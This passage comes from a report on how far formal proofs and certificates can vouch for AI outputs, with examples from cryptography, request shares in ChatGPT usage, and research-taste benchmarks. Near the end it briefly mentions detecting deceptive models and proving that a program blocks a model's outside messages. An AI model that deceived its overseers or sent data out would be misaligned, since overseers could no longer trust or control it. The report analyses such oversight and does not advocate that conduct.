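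The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed two weeks earlier, estimated how many operations the attack would need in practice. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) puts the number far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations for the smallest versions of the standards, under assumptions that favour the attacker. By comparison, the universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The panel also notes that the standards reach higher security levels by raising k and keep n at 256, whereas the speed-up appears as n grows. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Scott Aaronson as saying that the number of operations rises exponentially with a power of k. How much the result matters may depend on whether someone can reduce that growth.

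The panel did not prove these judgements in Lean. It used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate the resources it would need, then applied its own expertise. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change of keys is the greater risk.

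CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, and Tsai quotes a Reuters report in which Anthropic said its "long-term confidence" in the two standards had fallen. Someone who relies on ML-KEM to keep a message secret for a week can ignore the result, but for medical records that must stay secret for 50 years, it is a reason to follow the panel's advice and choose the highest security level available. The panel also recommends hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. The proof for a well-designed hybrid assumes only that problem A or problem B is hard, which is safer than assuming that a particular one is.

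Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack on unstructured lattices. The panel counts this, along with the new theorems, as meaningful evidence that these lattices are secure. But the failure to find an attack reflects only the search that was done, and no certificate shows that a better search would also fail.

Richard De Millo, co-author of the 1979 argument against program proofs, makes the same distinction in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). He writes that a formal proof doesn't establish every claim in the published papers, and that faster growth rates don't amount to a practical attack. He adds that news coverage still described the result as cracking advanced encryption.

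Other assumptions have held up less well. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. These are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, but they plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years ahead of schedule. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and, as the companies point out, have always existed. A security proof that assumed the affected problems were hard is as valid as before, but it may now offer much less assurance of security. Since the companies haven't published the details, the recipient of a security proof can't yet tell whether it is affected.

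### Authentic inputs

Digital signatures are the usual way to show that the data in a certificate came from the right source, but a correctly signed figure can still be false, as in the tax example.

Suppose a vaccine must stay below 8 °C, and a delivery company supplies a proof that every signed temperature reading during the journey was below that limit. If the driver put the thermometer in a separate cool box, every signature is genuine but the vaccine may still be ruined. The driver could also resend yesterday's readings. Including the time in each signed message prevents this if the thermometer's clock is reliable. Using three thermometers in different places makes cheating harder, unless one person packs all three. The braking controller has the same weakness. A mirror or a bright light might make its sensor wrong by 50 metres, and signing the reading would not correct the error.

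The signature scheme for DNA synthesisers concentrates the risk in the governing body's signing key. If a thief steals the key, the synthesiser will make whatever the thief signs, and the proof will still hold.

Recipients also need to know that the proof describes the machine they have. Dickson asks how the owner of a synthesiser could confirm that its circuits match the ones in the proof, with no manufacturing defects and no hidden back door. He thinks only intensive and continuing physical inspection could confirm this. Omohundro wants tamper-sensing hardware and a signed history for every component, from manufacture to maintenance. That would make it harder to swap parts later, but the first entry still depends on whoever inspected the part.

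Dickson makes the same complaint about chatbots, because a user on the internet cannot see which system is answering. Cryptography helps more here than he acknowledged, since a proof of inference can show which model produced an answer. The user still has to learn from a trustworthy source which model the safety proof covered.

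## Estimating how much of what matters can be certified

The share of AI outputs that certificates could cover depends on whether it is measured by number of answers, time saved or money at risk. Suppose an office sends an AI system 100 requests. Ninety are questions and emails that save two minutes each, and ten are small programs that save three hours each. If certificates existed only for the programs, they would cover 10% of the answers. But the programs save 30 of the 33 hours saved in total, so they would cover 91% of the time saved. If one of the questions was whether to sign a ten-year lease, most of the money at risk may depend on an answer with no certificate.

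In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise benchmarks that choose fields of work by their share of the economy, because the effects of AI are so uneven. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, and leaves out government and real estate. Engineers already use formal verification in four of the 11 fields (36%): chip design, hardware design, cybersecurity and software engineering. Formal verification can check much less than 36% of the work, though, since a chip designer, for example, also has to decide what the chip should do.

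### A calculation from ChatGPT conversations

Requests are the easiest unit to count. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used a language model to sort about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 by topic. The study does not discuss certificates, so the last two columns of the table are this report's own rough classification. "Whole" means someone could write the entire claim as a formal statement, and "part" means someone could do this for a useful part of it. Each label describes the typical request in its row.

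| Type of request | Share | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical calculation | 3.0% | Whole | Whole |
| Programming and data analysis | 4.6% | Part | Whole |
| Facts, products and recipes | 21.3% | None | Part |
| Tutoring | 10.2% | None | Part |
| Editing, translation and summaries | 18.7% | None | Part |
| How-to and health advice | 14.2% | None | None |
| Personal writing, fiction and ideas | 13.3% | None | None |
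| Images and other media | 5.9% | None | None |
| Chat, role play and unclassified | 8.8% | None | None |

The strict reading assumes that users keep making requests as they do now. A request for a program rarely specifies what the program should do with every input, so a certificate could cover only some of its behavior, such as that it never crashes. The generous reading assumes that the user and the AI system work out a full specification together. It also counts the small formal parts of ordinary answers. For example, a summary could come with a proof that every sentence it quotes appears in the original, and a list of train times could come with a proof that it matches a timetable signed by the railway company.

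The strict reading gives

whole 3.0%, part 4.6%, none 92.4%.

The generous reading gives

whole 3.0 + 4.6 = 7.6%, part 21.3 + 10.2 + 18.7 = 50.2%, none 42.2%.

People could state the whole claim formally for between 3% and 8% of requests, and at least part of it for between 8% and 58%. The second range is too wide to be much use, and its upper end overstates how much certificates can cover, because a summary can quote every sentence correctly and still leave out the one that matters. The upper end combines the 7.6% of requests that are fully formal with the 50.2% that are only partly formal. We can discount the partly formal requests by guessing how much of an answer's value the formal part accounts for on average. If it is a quarter, the total falls to 7.6 + 50.2/4, or about 20%, and if it is a tenth, the total is about 13%.

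The data are also old and cover only personal accounts, which leaves out the agents that now write software for companies, so programming is probably a larger share of all AI use than the table suggests. The estimate also depends heavily on the mix of users. Anthropic's Economic Index of February 2025 put 37% of conversations with its model Claude under computer and mathematical tasks. If all of those had a complete formal statement, the figure for Claude would be about five times the generous figure for ChatGPT, mainly because the two products attracted different users.

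### Good work without a certificate

Many requests in the "none" rows are for work that people pay for. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the standards it expects of people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models in October averaged 65%. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard.

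A certificate could show that the budget in a research plan adds up, but not that the research is worth doing. Success on tasks with checkable answers is a poor guide to success on other tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks, but Hong and colleagues found Astra 17 points behind on office tasks. They point out that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade.

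Research judgement is even harder to grade. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers often disagreed, sometimes over how well a technique would work and sometimes because one of them had misread the text. Estimated agreement was 53% before they discussed the proposals in pairs. Afterwards, it was 68% among judgements that the researchers felt strongly confident about. Also restricting the count to the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five raised agreement to 77%. That figure therefore describes unusually clear cases, and researchers would agree less often about ordinary proposals.

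The best model in the study, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' favourite in 60% of the pairs, and in 69% of the 74 pairs where the two proposals answered different questions. These figures imply that it got about 51 of those 74 right, but only about 4 of the 18 where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues have some evidence that in such pairs models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question. The test is too small to rank models reliably, with a margin of about 10 points either way on each model's score. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though they were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

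Signed votes could certify that most of a panel preferred proposal A to proposal B, but not that A is better, since the panel may be wrong. *IdeaTaste* (2026) instead measures how closely the ideas of AI agents match research that people later published, as a proxy for merit. It acknowledges that a close match doesn't by itself make an idea good, and that people may have overlooked a valuable direction. To examine this, experts judged proposals and papers without knowing which came from AI. Among the ideas that had no match, they rated the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than the human papers. This suggests that the models weren't merely showing different preferences, but the evidence is still expert opinion.

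A developer who has no certificate might ask another model to check the work. *rTaste* (2026) cites studies in which automated judges reproduced expert preferences only partially or little better than chance. It also cites one in which models judging the soundness of proposals leaned strongly towards approval. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A second model can still catch obvious mistakes, but its approval has nothing like the soundness of a proof checker's, and it gives the recipient almost no information if the model approves almost everything.

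### Cheaper proofs

The argument that certificates will cover a growing share of AI outputs starts with the falling cost of proofs. Expert teams spent years on landmark projects such as CompCert and seL4. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, using AI agents and ordinary consumer subscriptions, built and verified a complete system in five weeks, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. The strength of the guarantee varies by layer, and the author is a specialist in formal methods who does not claim that others could do the same. Even so, this project and the 123 libraries that Anthropic covered are good evidence that proofs have become much cheaper.

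Cheaper proofs help only with claims that someone has stated formally. Mike Dodds begins Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* by distinguishing difficult things from merely expensive ones. Proving a precise theorem about a program used to be expensive, and AI is making it cheap. Working out what "a good birthday message for my sister" means is difficult, and more computing power doesn't obviously fix that. Even if proofs were free, certificates could cover the whole claim in at most 7.6% of requests, on the generous reading of the ChatGPT data.

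AI systems can raise that limit somewhat by helping to write specifications. Moving programming and data analysis from "part" to "whole" in this way adds 4.6 percentage points. The gain would be much larger in a company that uses AI mainly to write code. But someone would still have to confirm that each specification matches what the users need, and faster proofs don't speed up that check.

### Splitting the work into parts

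Another way to raise the share is to redesign the work. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* recommends sealing most components off from people and the natural world, because a component that deals only with other software is easier to specify. Engineers would then verify the system end to end to catch mistakes in the connections between components. Keles also expects people to build their technology around the parts they can verify.

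Suppose an AI system reads suppliers' invoices and decides whether the work was good enough to pay for. That decision is a matter of judgement, so no certificate covers it. But a separate program can make the payments, and a certificate can show that this program uses only approved accounts and pays out no more than £20,000 a day. Even if the AI system wrongly approves every invoice, the company can't lose more than £20,000 a day through this program. The certificate covers only a small share of the claims involved, but it could prevent much of the harm from wrong judgements.

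*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, applies this reasoning to the systems that AI runs on. It ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It says that verification cannot remove every risk, but argues that securing only what people can define formally would still leave an AI agent with far fewer ways to exploit a system.

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one project of this kind, Keystone, which ARIA funds. Keystone's researchers want to build software with machine-checked guarantees that delivers language models' answers to customers. Many customers can share one graphics processor, so a fault in this software could expose one customer's queries to another. A proof that this never happens would protect medical queries as well as programming ones, but it would not show that any of the answers were right.

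Splitting does less for the accuracy of an answer than for limiting damage. Suppose an answer takes ten steps and is right only if every step is. Nine steps are routine and each is right 99% of the time, while the tenth needs judgement and is right 80% of the time. If mistakes are independent, the answer is right with probability

0.99⁹ × 0.8 = 0.73.

Certifying all nine routine steps raises the probability of a correct answer to 0.8. Certificates now cover 90% of the steps, but the answer is still wrong one time in five. A developer who advertised the 90% figure would mislead customers about how often the answer is right.

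Hatfield-Dodds doubts that people could avoid the uncertified step for long by using AI only as a tool for narrow, checkable tasks. As soon as a company releases such a tool, somebody will ask it for the best action to take, expressed as commands for a robot, and a simple loop that carries out each answer will turn the tool into an agent. A checker could limit the robot's speed and keep it in its own room, but choosing among the permitted actions would still take judgement.

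### Advice, forecasts and intentions

The opposing argument is that the outputs left uncertified include those people most need to trust. Health, fitness and personal care made up 5.7% of the ChatGPT conversations, more than programming did. An error in some of those answers could do far more harm than a crash in a small program. A proof can confirm that a dose follows from a patient's weight and a published formula, but advice on whether to have an operation also depends on an examination and on which risks the patient would rather take.

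An AI system's forecasts can be partly checked against a long record of outcomes. If the system gives a bridge repair a 70% chance of finishing by June, a certificate could show that the figure follows from a stated model, but not that the model is any good. Neither outcome would refute that single forecast. But if the system is well calibrated, between 61 and 79 out of 100 independent 70% forecasts should usually come true. Such a record is a reasonable basis for trusting weather forecasts, which are made daily, but it may not exist for a new kind of war or a new technology.

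Intentions are harder to test. Baig and colleagues cite detecting deceptive models as an example of a problem without a verifiable answer, because it depends on attributing beliefs and intentions to a model. A developer can prove that a program blocks every message to an outside address. That proof is useful whether or not the model would try to send one, but it doesn't show what the model would do with more freedom, which anyone deciding whether to grant that freedom needs to know.

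Some important things can be certified, so this argument goes too far if it implies otherwise. People also have to trust payment systems, encryption and aircraft software. These would carry a great deal of weight in a measure based on possible harm, but they get almost none in a count of requests because people rarely ask a chatbot about them. Proofs that are easy to produce could make such systems much safer even if the share of certified chatbot answers hardly changed.

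The part that cannot be certified matters most where a checker has no safe default to enforce. ARIA hopes that formal guarantees will let AI work in fields where a person now has to oversee every step. This seems realistic for the payment program, because refusing a doubtful payment usually does little harm. It is much less realistic for a system that advises a mayor whether to evacuate a city before a storm, because a needless evacuation can kill people in hospitals and on the roads, and staying can kill more.
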